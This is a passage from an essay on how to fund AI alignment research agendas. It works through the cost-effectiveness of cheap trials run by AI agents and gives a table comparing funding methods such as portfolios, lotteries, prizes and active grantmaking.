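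The value of a cheap trial depends on what it tests. Suppose there are 100 agendas, ten of them valuable, and each would cost $1 million to fund properly. Funding them all costs $10 million per valuable agenda. If a $50,000 trial passes six of the ten valuable agendas and 18 of the other 90, the funder spends $5 million on trials and $24 million on grants, or about $4.8 million per valuable agenda. But if the trial tests only whether agents can prove the theorems, the other 90 may pass as often as the valuable ten. If 60% of both groups pass, each valuable agenda costs about $10.8 million, more than it would without a trial.

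In a better trial, the agents would derive a prediction about a real network from the theory and then check it. This test could be run on learning theory now, but not on much of agent foundations, where the funder would still have to rely on an argument.

| Method | What the funder must judge | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits-based portfolio | The best and worst cases, and how much the projects have in common | One wrong assumption can sink every project | Mostly famous successes picked in hindsight |
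| Long support for people | Who will use freedom well | Shuts out people without a record | A large effect in biomedicine, without random assignment |
| Several grantmakers | Their judgement and independence | In a small field they ask the same experts | No direct test in alignment |
| Lottery above a threshold | Where to set the threshold | Ignores what reviewers know about the finalists | Science funders use it, but alignment has no results |
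| Prizes and later payment | Which problem to reward, and whether an answer is good | Researchers need the money earlier | A 2022 contest produced many ideas and no solution |
| Active grantmaking | Which question matters and who could answer it | Nobody can commission an unforeseen idea | Early programmes, few results |
| Trial by AI labour | Whether the question and the answer are relevant | Tests success much better than relevance | Strong for measurable faults and stated theorems |
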